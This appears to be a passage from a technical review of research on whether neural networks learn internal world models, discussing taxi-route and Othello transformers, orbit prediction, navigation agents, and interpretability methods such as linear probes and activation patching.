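Probes could read the current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. Separate probes for each direction identified where a move would lead in 89% of cases at intersections left out of their training. When the researchers edited the model's activations to relocate the taxi, the model usually chose a move that fitted the new location. This is good evidence that the model represents its state and that the representation affects its moves. The activations also contain information about which intersection comes next, which is evidence of a transition model.

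The model seems to choose among legal moves by a simpler method, the heuristic of heading toward the destination along whatever streets are available. Its activations encode the compass direction of the destination, which favors moves in that direction. When Beckmann and colleagues removed this encoding, at least 99.5% of moves remained legal, but the share of distant destinations that the model reached fell from 94% to 23%. The experiments don't show that the model compares possible routes before it turns.

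The failures come partly from how the model stores the map. It represents more than 4,500 intersections as directions in a space with far fewer dimensions, so the directions overlap. If the signal for the true intersection weakens, the signal for another can become stronger, and the model may make a turn that is legal only at the other one. This happens mostly at least 60 moves into a ride, when the destination is still at least 20 moves away. Such situations made up 0.1% of all situations in ordinary rides and 5.4% in the rides used to draw the map, but they accounted for 57% of the rides that left the street network.

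A model can also score low on the compression test even if it starts in the right place and rarely gets lost. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes and found that the model had located the shared intersection correctly after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed. The errors came later, during the continuations. When the researchers kept the routes the same and moved the destination from under five moves away to more than 60, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. Continuations to the most distant destinations were about 85 moves long, so with 30 continuations per pair, the model had to accept about 2,550 steps in a row.

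The reply does not fully answer the criticism of the model. Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the true intersection after every move, which raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and the success rate under deliberately unhelpful detours from 63% to 72%, but many failures remained. A passenger would also get lost just as often with a driver who had a good map but lost track of their location as with one who had a bad map.

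The original conclusion is better supported for the two models trained on shortest paths. Using the same method, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13% and 17% of intersections from them. Vafa and colleagues' probes had read locations from the same models with over 90% accuracy, so these figures depend heavily on how the activations are read. But the two models' poor scores on the other tests of the map, and their sharp drop in performance under detours, also support the conclusion.

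Different training can reduce the failures. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained models on the random walks for six passes through the data instead of one, because performance was still improving after the first. Ordinary next-turn training then gave a compression score of 0.65, and 85% of rides were valid with 75% random detours. They also trained a model to predict its own next internal state from the current one and the next turn, which rewards it for keeping a compact summary of the ride. This raised the compression score to 0.71 and the share of valid rides to 95%.

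Training a model to predict several turns ahead had mixed effects. In experiments by Teoh and colleagues, a model trained this way also reached 95% under detours, but its compression score was no better than an ordinarily trained model's. On the shortest-path data, *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports gains in both compression and robustness to detours, though it tested only a 1% chance of a detour per turn.

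### Adapting a model to many small tasks

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test how a model learns. Any small set of examples is compatible with many rules, and a learner's *inductive bias* is its tendency to settle on some of these rules rather than others. Vafa and colleagues reason that a model organized around the state of its world should learn rules that depend on that state. Their test, which they call an *inductive bias probe*, does not read activations, unlike the probes discussed so far.

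To run this test in the town, we would give each of the 16 intersections a random label, 0 or 1. We would then show the model a few routes, each with the label of the intersection where it ends, and train it briefly to predict the labels. If "east, north" has the label 1, a model that organizes routes by intersection should also predict 1 for "north, east", which ends at the same intersection, even if that route was not among the examples. We would repeat this with new random labels, starting from a fresh copy of the original model each time.

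Let $\phi(x)$ be the state that history $x$ leads to, and let $\hat m_D(x)$ be the label the model predicts after training on the small data set $D$. The two measures are

$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\big[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big],$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1 - \Pr\big[\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big].$$

R-IB is high if the model respects states, giving the same label to histories that end in the same state. D-IB is high if the model distinguishes states, giving labels that vary independently to histories that end in different states. A model that always predicts 1 has a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero. Because even a perfect learner would give two different states the same random label half the time, Vafa and colleagues rescale the results so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

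The Othello experiments used several kinds of network, each trained on 20 million games and then adapted to 100 data sets of 100 examples each. The test openings all contained the same moves in different orders, so a model could not do well just by noticing which moves had occurred. The transformer's preferred next move was legal 99.9% of the time. The table compares this transformer with one that had no training on Othello before the new tasks.

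| Test | No Othello training | Trained on Othello games |
|---|---|---|
| R-IB | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| D-IB | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Which color has more tiles | 75% correct | 96% correct |
| Which half of the board has more black tiles | 86% correct | 97% correct |
| Whether black has more tiles on the edge | 97% correct | 99.6% correct |

Training on Othello did not improve the transformer's R-IB, and its D-IB fell. A likely reason is that the networks seem to group boards by their legal next moves, which is the information their original task required. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves, and the other networks showed the same pattern. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the whole board, it often got some tiles wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

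The last three rows of the table suggest that the transformer had learned something useful about the board. Each of these tasks depends on the positions of the tiles, and training on Othello raised the transformer's accuracy on all of them, even though it lowered the D-IB. Vafa and colleagues emphasize that networks with better scores on the inductive bias probe generally did better on these tasks, but that trend is across networks, not within the transformer. The most natural explanation is that the transformer had information about the tiles but did not rely on it when given only a few examples with arbitrary labels.

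### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

The same paper describes a test of whether a transformer that predicts orbits has learned the physics behind them. Vafa and colleagues trained one on sequences of planet positions, recorded at regular intervals, from 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. The proposed state consisted of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, from which Newton's laws determine the next position. When the researchers adapted the model to small tasks whose answers were simple functions of this state, it often gave different predictions for similar states and similar predictions for very different ones.

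They then trained the model to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. They used an automated search to look for a formula that fitted the model's predictions in each of five samples of solar systems.

| Sample | Recovered formula for the force, up to a constant |
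|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r-0.24)}\right)+1.45\right)\cdot\frac{1}{1/r+m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48/m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three of them do not include the distance. When the researchers gave the true state to a simple method that copies from the most similar examples, the same search recovered the right law all five times, so the search works when the predictions are good. But because it always returns some formula, the table is best read as a sign that the predictions followed no simple law, not as evidence that the transformer had stored five different laws.

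Missing information about mass does not fully explain the model's poor force predictions. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star, so a list of positions does not reveal it. But the training data also included two known forces from each test system. A separate test on our own solar system also scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the effect of mass, and the predictions were still poor.

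Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so at the start of training, neighboring bins were as unrelated as distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that the trained model had only partly learned which bins were close together. A circular orbit appeared in its internal coordinates as a fuzzy cloud, which makes it hard to calculate a distance, let alone a force.

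They then trained transformers on continuous coordinates, adding noise to make long predictions more stable. These networks learned different representations depending on how many past positions they could use.

| Past positions available | Shape of the orbit | Force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $R^2 \approx 0.998$ | $R^2 \approx 0.9$ |
| 2 | $R^2 \approx 0.9$ | $R^2 \approx 0.999$ |

The figures show how well a linear probe could read each quantity from the activations. A network with a long history can fit an ellipse to the path so far and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. A network with only two positions has to work out how the planet's motion is changing, and knowing the force helps with that. The ellipse-fitting networks also predicted more accurately. A network may therefore fail a test for Newtonian state because it represents a different state well.

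This is a plausible account of the original failure, but Liu and colleagues did not run the inductive bias probe on their networks. Even if the force can be read from a network's activations, the network may not use it in a new task. Their simulations were also simpler. Every star had the same mass, so the force they looked for depended only on the planet's current position.

### What poor transfer can mean

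The inductive bias probe can therefore give a low score for at least three reasons. The network may not represent any state, it may represent a different state from the one proposed, or it may represent the right state but the new training may not use it. Unlike a revaluation test, in which the agent has to adjust without relearning its choice, the probe changes the network's weights, so its result depends on which changes the training happens to make.

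In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained a transformer on seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. Park gave the network only code names for the cities, not their coordinates, but its activations came to contain a recognizable map of the world. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean and taught them to the network through one kind of question at a time. Training on angles made the network much better at answering the other kinds of question about the new cities, but after training on distances, it could use the new cities only in questions about distance.

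The network started both experiments with the same map, so its failure after training on distances cannot mean that the map was missing. Unlike the inductive bias probe, Park's test adds new places rather than new labels for old ones. Still, a researcher who had tried only distances could easily have concluded that the network had no general map.

The Othello results may have a similar explanation. Other researchers have found representations of the board in similar networks, and results from the taxi model suggest how such representations could coexist with a low D-IB. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi model's representations of intersections with the same legal moves tend to be close together, although a probe can still tell the individual intersections apart. If a network arranges its representations of Othello boards in the same way, brief training on a few labeled examples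 will tend to spread each label to other boards with the same legal moves. The network would then seem to ignore differences between these boards, even though its activations still record them. To check this, a researcher would have to run the inductive bias probe on a network and also read that network's activations.

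## Reading world states from a network's activations

Researchers usually read world states from a network's activations with a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a chosen fact about the world from those activations. The intersections in the taxi study came from probes, as do most reports of maps inside navigating agents. An accurate probe shows that the fact can be recovered from the activations, but not that the network computed the fact or that the network's actions depend on it.

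### How a linear probe works

Suppose an obstacle blocks the top-middle cell of the nine-cell grid in some episodes, and we want to know whether a trained network represents whether that cell is blocked.

1. Run the network for many episodes and record its activations $h$ at one layer.
2. Label each record with the true state from the simulator, "blocked" or "open".
3. Leave the network's weights alone and fit a classifier that predicts the label from $h$.
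4. Measure the classifier's accuracy on new episodes.

A *linear* probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{blocked} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Here is an example with two activations, where fitting has produced the weights $w = (2, -2)$ and $b = 0$.

| True state | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $2h_1 - 2h_2$ | Probability of "blocked" |
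|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Blocked | 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Open | 1 | 2 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Open | 2 | 3.5 | −3 | 0.05 |

The difference between $h_1$ and $h_2$ separates the two states, but neither activation does so alone, because $h_1$ is 2 in both a blocked case and an open one, and the values of $h_2$ overlap. If a new episode gives (4, 3.4), the total is 1.2 and the probe assigns "blocked" a probability of 0.77.

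The test needs whole new episodes because activations barely change from one step to the next. A probe could do well on held-out steps of an episode it was trained on just by memorizing the neighboring steps. Accuracy also needs a baseline. If the cell is open 90% of the time, a probe that always predicts "open" scores 90%.

A linear probe can miss information that is present in the activations. If the blocked cases were at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the open ones at (0, 1) and (1, 0), no straight line would separate them, but a probe with a hidden layer could. However, a more powerful probe can also compute more of the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations.

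### Three problems and their controls

| Problem | Control | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The input already reveals the fact | Train the same kind of probe on the raw input | It is about as accurate |
| The probe works out the fact itself | Probe an untrained network, or train the probe on random labels | Accuracy stays high |
| The network does not use the fact | Change the activations that encode it | The network acts as before |

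A probe may compute a fact from other information stored in the network. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) illustrate this with Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of Othello moves. Its activations might record only the moves so far, and a powerful enough probe could learn the rules of Othello during its own training and use them to reconstruct the board. An untrained network of the same design is a useful comparison, because random weights often preserve much of the input. If a probe does equally well on the untrained network, the original network's training probably contributed little to the probe's accuracy.

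Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. Their probes predicted each word's part of speech (noun, verb, etc.) from the activations of a language network. For the *control task*, they gave every distinct word a random tag and trained the same probes to predict these tags, which a probe can do only by memorizing which word has which tag. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

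| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer barely improves accuracy on the real task but greatly increases the ability to memorize. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property.

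Low selectivity is harder to interpret. If a network has one activation for each of the nine grid cells, and only the current cell's activation is on, a linear probe can learn "top row" perfectly. It can also learn any random labeling of the cells, so its selectivity is zero even though the network represents position perfectly. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) similarly questions whether success on random labels is due to the probe alone. Control tasks also measure memorization, while the worry in the Othello case is that the probe learns rules. Control tasks therefore help check a probe's power but can't determine what a network represents.

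Researchers have to intervene to find out whether a network uses a fact. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes amnesic probing, a method that removes the information a probe found and measures how the network's behavior changes. Studies using this method found that a probe's accuracy does not always match how important the information is to the task. The removal has to be complete, because the network could use whatever is left. It also has to be selective, because damage to other information could change the behavior too.

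### Conditions for a world model

The definition by Li and colleagues turns several of these checks into formal conditions. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world $w$ is the actual living room, and a camera turns it into an image $\alpha(w)$. The network's earlier layers, $f_1$, turn the image into activations $z$, and its later layers, $f_2$, turn $z$ into commands for the motors. The proposed world model is the robot's position on a floor plan, which we can write as $\varphi(w)$. The activations contain this model if some probe $g$ satisfies

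$$g\big(f_1(\alpha(w))\big) = \varphi(w).$$

Both $g$ and $\varphi$ must belong to classes of simple functions chosen in advance. Otherwise almost any activations would qualify, because a complicated enough $g$ could compute the position from them. In practice the equation only has to hold approximately. Li and colleagues then add four conditions that a particular model may or may not meet.

| Condition | Requirement | A vacuum cleaner that fails it |
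|---|---|---|
| Learned | No equally simple function gives the position from the input | A beacon sends the robot its coordinates |
| Emergent | No equally simple function gives the position from the output | The robot's task is to report its position |
| Causal | The modeled position determines some aspect of the output, such as the direction of travel | The robot tracks its position but steers at random |
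| Causally complete | The modeled position determines the whole output | The robot also slows down when its battery is low |

Their example of a causal model is in a network that predicts the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative reviews when researchers fixed that neuron at zero and positive ones when they fixed it at one. This model of the reviewer's mood is not causally complete, because the mood alone is not enough to predict the next character.

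A causal relationship can seem to hold when it doesn't. One group of activations might encode the vacuum's position while the motors depend on a different group that also varies with position. The first group would then predict the direction of travel on every ordinary run without causing it. Li and colleagues therefore suggest testing the network with activations that ordinary inputs never produce, created by editing one group and leaving the other alone.

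The "learned" condition is stricter than it looks, because a sequence of observations can contain far more information than any single one. The state of a swinging pendulum is its angle and its speed. The speed can't be computed from one reading of the angle, but it is roughly the difference between two readings taken 0.1 seconds apart, divided by 0.1. A linear probe would therefore recover the full state from a network that only stored its last two readings. Li and colleagues cite a theorem by Floris Takens that generalizes this. For a system with $n$ state variables, $2n + 1$ successive readings of a single quantity are usually enough to reconstruct the state up to a smooth change of coordinates. The raw-input baseline for an agent with memory should therefore include its whole history of observations.

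The definition covers only states, so a vacuum cleaner could meet all four conditions without being able to predict where any move would lead. It would only have to work out its position from the camera image and look up a motor command for that position.

### Agents that navigate blind

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to navigate simulated copies of real houses. At each step an agent receives the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading, all relative to where it started. It has no camera or sense of touch. It can move forward 25 centimeters, turn 10 degrees left or right, or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 centimeters of the goal. Its memory is 3,072 numbers that a recurrent network updates at every step. Training was model-free and rewarded progress toward the goal, with nothing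 to encourage mapping.

In 18 unfamiliar houses, the agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time. Their path efficiency averaged 62.9%. An episode's efficiency is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the agent's route, or zero if the agent fails.

The high success rate does not require a map. Wijmans and colleagues compared the agents with a "Bug" algorithm, which heads for the goal, follows any wall it hits and heads for the goal again once it is past the obstacle. They gave the algorithm an unfair advantage by telling it at each wall whether left or right was better. It always reached the goal, but with an efficiency of only 46%. The agents, too, spent most of their time near walls. They were more efficient, so they were doing more than this version of wall-following, but they could have been using a better rule, such as one based on how houses are usually laid out.

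Memorized routes can't explain the result, because the houses were new to the agents. Wijmans and colleagues also trained agents in one house at a time, with coordinates that stayed the same between episodes. These agents learned nearly perfect routes, did not follow walls, and failed completely in other houses.

A linear probe on an agent's memory predicted whether its last move had caused a collision with 98% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Ten of the memory's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96%. The agent has no collision sensor, so it must infer collisions from moving less than expected. But a wall-following heuristic needs this information too, and a probe on the raw inputs could also detect collisions from the last two positions.

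The memory experiments are more informative. When Wijmans and colleagues limited the agents to their most recent observations, performance improved with longer limits up to about 1,000 steps, during which an agent travels 89 meters on average. With only the current observation, the agents almost always failed. An agent that only follows the wall beside it should not need such a long memory. However, an agent could benefit from remembering a few facts for a long time, such as where it first hit a wall, without storing a map.

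### Giving one agent's memory to another

Wijmans and colleagues next took the memory of an agent that had reached its goal and gave it to a second agent, which then attempted the same journey. They had trained the second agent to start with memories of this kind. Its efficiency was 85.0%, about 22 points higher than the first agent's. Some of this gain did not come from the memory, partly because the second agent attempted only journeys that the first had completed. In a fairer comparison, second agents with a transplanted memory scored 13 points higher than second agents that started with an empty one. When the researchers moved an untrained network along the same path and transplanted its memory, the second agent did no better than with an empty memory.

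This is good evidence that the memory contains useful information about the particular house, which a pure wall-follower would not need to store. The memory was equally useful for the trip back from the goal to the start, so it is not just a list of turns to repeat.

The memory could still be a record of the first agent's route with detours removed. In a sample of 216 episodes, 62% contained at least one detour that roughly formed a loop, and the average detour took 101 steps. The second agents skipped many of these detours. But Wijmans and colleagues also found that an agent's past positions are harder to decode from its memory if they were part of a detour. If the memory mostly leaves out detours, a second agent can avoid them without comparing any routes.

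The second agents also went through places the first had never visited, which a wall-follower retracing its path would not do. In episodes where the first agent was less efficient than average, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 meters from the nearest point on the first agent's, or 0.55 meters on the way back. This suggests the second agents could use the memory to make some guesses about open space. The distances are only one or two steps, though, so an agent that remembered a route and cut its corners might do much the same.

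Finally, Wijmans and colleagues trained a nonlinear decoder to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory, limited to areas within 2.5 meters of its path. They scored each plan by *intersection over union*, the area that the predicted and true plans share divided by the total area they cover together. The predicted plans were informative but rough. They scored 32.5% on average, compared with 12.5% for plans decoded from an untrained network's memory, and two plans of equal area would score 33% if half of each overlapped the other.

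Some of the detail in the decoded map comes from the decoder. When an agent has walked along one wall, the decoder often draws a second wall parallel to it, because corridors are common in houses. Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that the decoder needs this general knowledge as well as the agent's memory. An untrained network is also a weaker control than the raw input, because a decoder given the agent's full list of positions could mark every visited place as open and use the same general knowledge to fill in the surroundings.

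The memory transplants are therefore the main evidence for a map. They show that the memory holds spatial information that can guide an agent in either direction, but not that the agent predicts where possible routes would lead and compares them.

The result also may not extend to agents that can see, since they have less need to remember where walls are. For agents with a depth camera, the decoded maps scored 40.1% with trained memories and 42.9% with untrained ones, although trained memories did better on a different accuracy measure, 61.8% to 53.1%.

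### Later studies of navigating agents

Li and Liu (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, trained a recurrent agent in ten-by-ten mazes where it could see only the three-by-three area around it. It reached the goal in 96% of 10,000 new mazes. They found combinations of activations that correlated strongly with the shape of the agent's path, and disturbing these doubled path length and halved success. The disturbance results are evidence that these activations affect the agent's behavior, which the correlations alone could not show. They are weaker evidence about what the activations encode, since disturbing many kinds of useful activity would make an agent wander. A more specific test would be to change the encoded position and see whether the agent's next turn can be correctly predicted from the change.

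In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) studied agents that search for food and water and avoid predators in large arenas. In some experiments, they also trained the agents to report their own position. Without this training, performance fell in large arenas but not in small ones, so tracking position seems to help in larger arenas. But an agent trained to report its position does not have an "emergent" model of it in the sense of Li and colleagues. Also, the probes for past and future positions were trained on the first three quarters of each episode and tested on the last quarter, so they had to generalize to later moments but not to a new arena.

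A network's training data can affect whether it forms a map, as in the taxi study. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained one transformer on random walks through four-by-four grids and others to produce shortest paths. The cells had new random names in each grid, so the networks had to work out the layout from the text. In the random-walk network, a linear probe could read a cell's coordinates with an $R^2$ of about 0.93 by the eighth of twelve layers.

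Baumgartner and colleagues then erased the activations for all the past directions, such as "north", at different layers. The random-walk network could hardly ever complete a loop of four to twelve moves when they did this in the early layers, but always could when they did it in the eighth layer or later. By that point it must have combined the directions into other activations. The shortest-path networks improved only gradually as the erasure moved to later layers, and they still depended on the directions in every layer. This supports the difference that the probes suggested, though it doesn't test whether the random-walk network uses the coordinates that the probe read.

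The random-walk network also seems to use a heuristic. After two or three moves, it predicted a valid next step every time and strongly tended to reverse the last move, which is always possible. Accuracy fell to 71% at around eleven moves and rose above 96% after thirty, by which time this tendency had almost disappeared. The network may rely on the heuristic until it has seen enough of the grid to use a map. If so, a test with only short walks would not have detected the map.

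*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) probed a general language model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved through grids described in text. On eleven-by-eleven grids, a probe with a hidden layer identified 75.7% of cells correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The decoded maps showed roughly where the agent and goal were but located walls poorly. Since the prompt spells out the entire grid with one symbol per cell, a probe on the raw input could read it perfectly. The result therefore shows which parts of the grid are still available at the end of the prompt, but doesn't test whether the model worked out a hidden state.

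Arghal and colleagues also checked the model's mistakes against its decoded map and found that, on average, 57.9% of moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right in the decoded one. This is consistent with the model choosing sensible moves based on an imprecise internal map. However, two of the four moves are often equally good on a grid, so many mistakes would count as right even in an unrelated map. At every grid size, the real grid also predicted the model's moves slightly better than the decoded map did.

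Interventions gave little evidence that the model uses the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues tried *activation patching*, which replaces some activations from one input with those from another, using grids where the agent or goal had moved. Patching one layer at the positions the probes had read did not affect the model's choices. Patching affected them only when it covered all layers at once, either at the symbols describing the grid or just before the answer. The model may store the map in several places, so that editing one leaves the others intact, or it may get the information directly from the description of the grid.

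### Information that a robot has but does not follow

In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) give an example of information that a probe can read but that rarely determines the choice it should. They tested four systems that control a robot arm from camera images and a written instruction. In training, each scene was usually paired with the same target object. Jiang and colleagues kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to name a different object that was visible and within reach. In simulation, the robots went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and the newly named object in 0.5% to 13.0%.

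Linear probes on two of the systems could identify the newly named object almost perfectly. This is unsurprising, because the probes read the activations for the instruction itself, which contains the object's name, but it does rule out the explanation that the robots failed because training had erased the name. The instruction's wording also affected what the robots did, though it rarely determined which object they picked up. On another set of tasks, replacing the instruction with a random sentence reduced success from at least 97% to between 4% and 12%.

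Two of the four robot systems had also learned to predict future video frames, but they still followed the new instruction in under 2% of trials.

Activations can also affect a network's answer even when probes recover little from them. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, patching the activations at the objects' positions changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count there. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations at the same positions, but patching them no longer changed the answer. A researcher who looked only where probes work best would have missed the middle-layer activations that affected the answer. Patching can locate such activations without revealing what information they carry.

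## Editing a network's internal board or map

To test whether a network uses a board or map that a probe can read, researchers perform an *intervention*, changing the network's activations and checking whether its output changes as expected. For example, if a network uses an internal board to choose its moves, changing a disc on that board from white to black should lead to moves that are legal on the edited board.

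### Three ways to change activations

The probe in the previous section calculated $2h_1 - 2h_2$ from two activations, and a positive total meant that the top-middle cell of the nine-cell grid was blocked. Suppose the cell is blocked and the activations are (3, 2.5), so the total is 1.

- *Ablation* removes information. A researcher could replace both activations with their averages over many episodes, so that they no longer depend on the obstacle. If the agent still walks around the obstacle, it doesn't need these two activations to do so.
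- *Activation patching* replaces activations with those from another input. If the researcher copies in (2, 3.5) from an episode in which the cell was open, the total becomes −3. An agent that relies on these activations should now walk into the obstacle.
- *Adding a direction* shifts the activations by a chosen amount, $h' = h + \alpha d$. Here $d = (-1, 1)$ leads from "blocked" to "open". With $\alpha = 1$, (3, 2.5) becomes (2, 3.5), the same as after patching.

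Ablation gives the least specific evidence, because the researcher can predict what the agent should do instead only with patching or an added direction. But these edits can push a network outside its normal range. With $\alpha = 3$, the activations become (0, 5.5) and the total is −11, while the totals in the recorded episodes ranged from −3 to 2. The agent's resulting behavior may be unrelated to obstacles.

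### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. A disc can change color many times in a game, so working out who owns each tile from a list of moves takes some calculation.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves. They generated 20 million games by choosing legal moves at random, and the network learned to predict each move from the ones before it, without being given the board or the rules. In new games its preferred move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorized games can't explain this, because when they removed every training game that began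 with one particular opening move out of the four possible ones, the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%.

Linear probes that classified each tile as black, white or empty were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. A probe with a hidden layer was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the seventh layer, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. This difference makes it unlikely that the probe was computing the board itself.

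To edit the board, Li and colleagues picked one disc, such as a white disc on E6, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified it as black. They had to do this in each of the last five layers. In one example, the layer after the first edit changed the disc back to its original color, because later layers still receive information from the unedited activations for earlier moves.

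They then took the network's top $N$ moves, where $N$ is the number of legal moves on the altered board, and counted the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them. The average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. Each wrong move counts twice because it takes the place of a legal one, so 0.12 errors is about six wrong moves per hundred boards.

The edits worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach, where the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network can't have stored responses to these whole boards, so it seems to combine information about separate tiles in a way that works even for new combinations.

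Li and colleagues also edited each tile in turn to map which discs a prediction depended on. For the network trained on random games, these were almost always the discs that made the move legal. For a second network, trained on championship games, many other discs mattered too, as we would expect if strong moves depend on the whole position.

### "Mine" and "yours"

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network encodes the board more simply than the first probes suggested. The network predicts moves for Black and White in turn, and both follow the same rules, so the relevant fact about a disc is whether it belongs to the player about to move. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate, while those for "black", "white" and "empty" never exceeded 75%. Guessing the most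 common state of each tile at each stage of the game is 61.8% accurate.

The original linear probes failed because their labels were "black" and "white" rather than "mine" and "yours". A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move. These two cases sit at opposite corners of a square, like the blocked cells at (0, 0) and (1, 1) in the previous section, so no straight line separates black discs from white ones.

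Nanda and colleagues edited the network's internal board by adding the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activations at every layer, and counted errors in the same way as before. They also found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped, and subtracted it to undo a capture.

| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 |
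| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Undo the capture of a disc | 1.69 | 0.49 |

These results are more convincing than those from the first edits. An optimizer that adjusts activations until a probe gives the desired output may find unusual activations that happen to work. This is much less likely with a single fixed direction.

The "flipped" direction records what changed after a move that a player has already made, whereas a transition model must cover moves that nobody has made yet. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for information about the rules in the network's activations after illegal moves. Linear probes could tell illegal moves from legal ones, and could also distinguish between moves onto an occupied tile, moves that captured nothing and moves by the wrong player. A measure of how far the activations shift from one turn to the next, which needs no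 labeled examples, ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, where chance is 50%. Cao and colleagues left causal tests to future work, so it is unknown whether the network uses this information.

### Boards that the output does not depend on

Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edited one layer at a time. They ran the network on one of two possible moves in a game, then changed its activations to represent the board after the other move. If the network used the edited board, its predictions should have resembled those it makes after that other move. In an eight-layer network, this worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had no effect on the predicted moves, although the board could still be decoded there with a linear probe at 99.5% accuracy.

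Hazineh and colleagues also trained networks with one layer, the smallest of which chose legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read the board from these networks about as well as from the first layer of the larger network, where it was 90.8% accurate. But editing the board inside the one-layer networks did not change their moves to match, although a four-layer network did respond to such edits.

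The one-layer network is therefore a clear case of information that a probe can read but the output doesn't depend on. The network may still have used the board inside its only layer. Almost no computation follows that layer, and editing its output can't change what the layer has already computed. Edits to the last two layers of the larger network may have failed for a similar reason, since the middle layers had probably done most of the computation by then.

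Late in a game, the network seems to have a shortcut for finding legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer where a probe could read the whole board correctly with the earliest layer where the network's top moves were all legal. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes came first, and increasingly often as the game went on. By then a growing share of the empty tiles are legal moves, so a rule that combines "empty" with a few facts about neighboring discs may be enough. But the board still mattered, since edits to it in 1,000 endgames left an average of only 0.112 errors. The network may therefore use both the shortcut and the board.

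### The same test on other models

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. All seven had error rates below 0.1% when trained on the full set of random games. Because probes can pick up accidental correlations, Yuan and Søgaard looked for a linear transformation that would turn one model's activations into another's for the same games. They report that the transformed activations matched closely, with up to 99% accuracy even when the method had no matching pairs to learn from.

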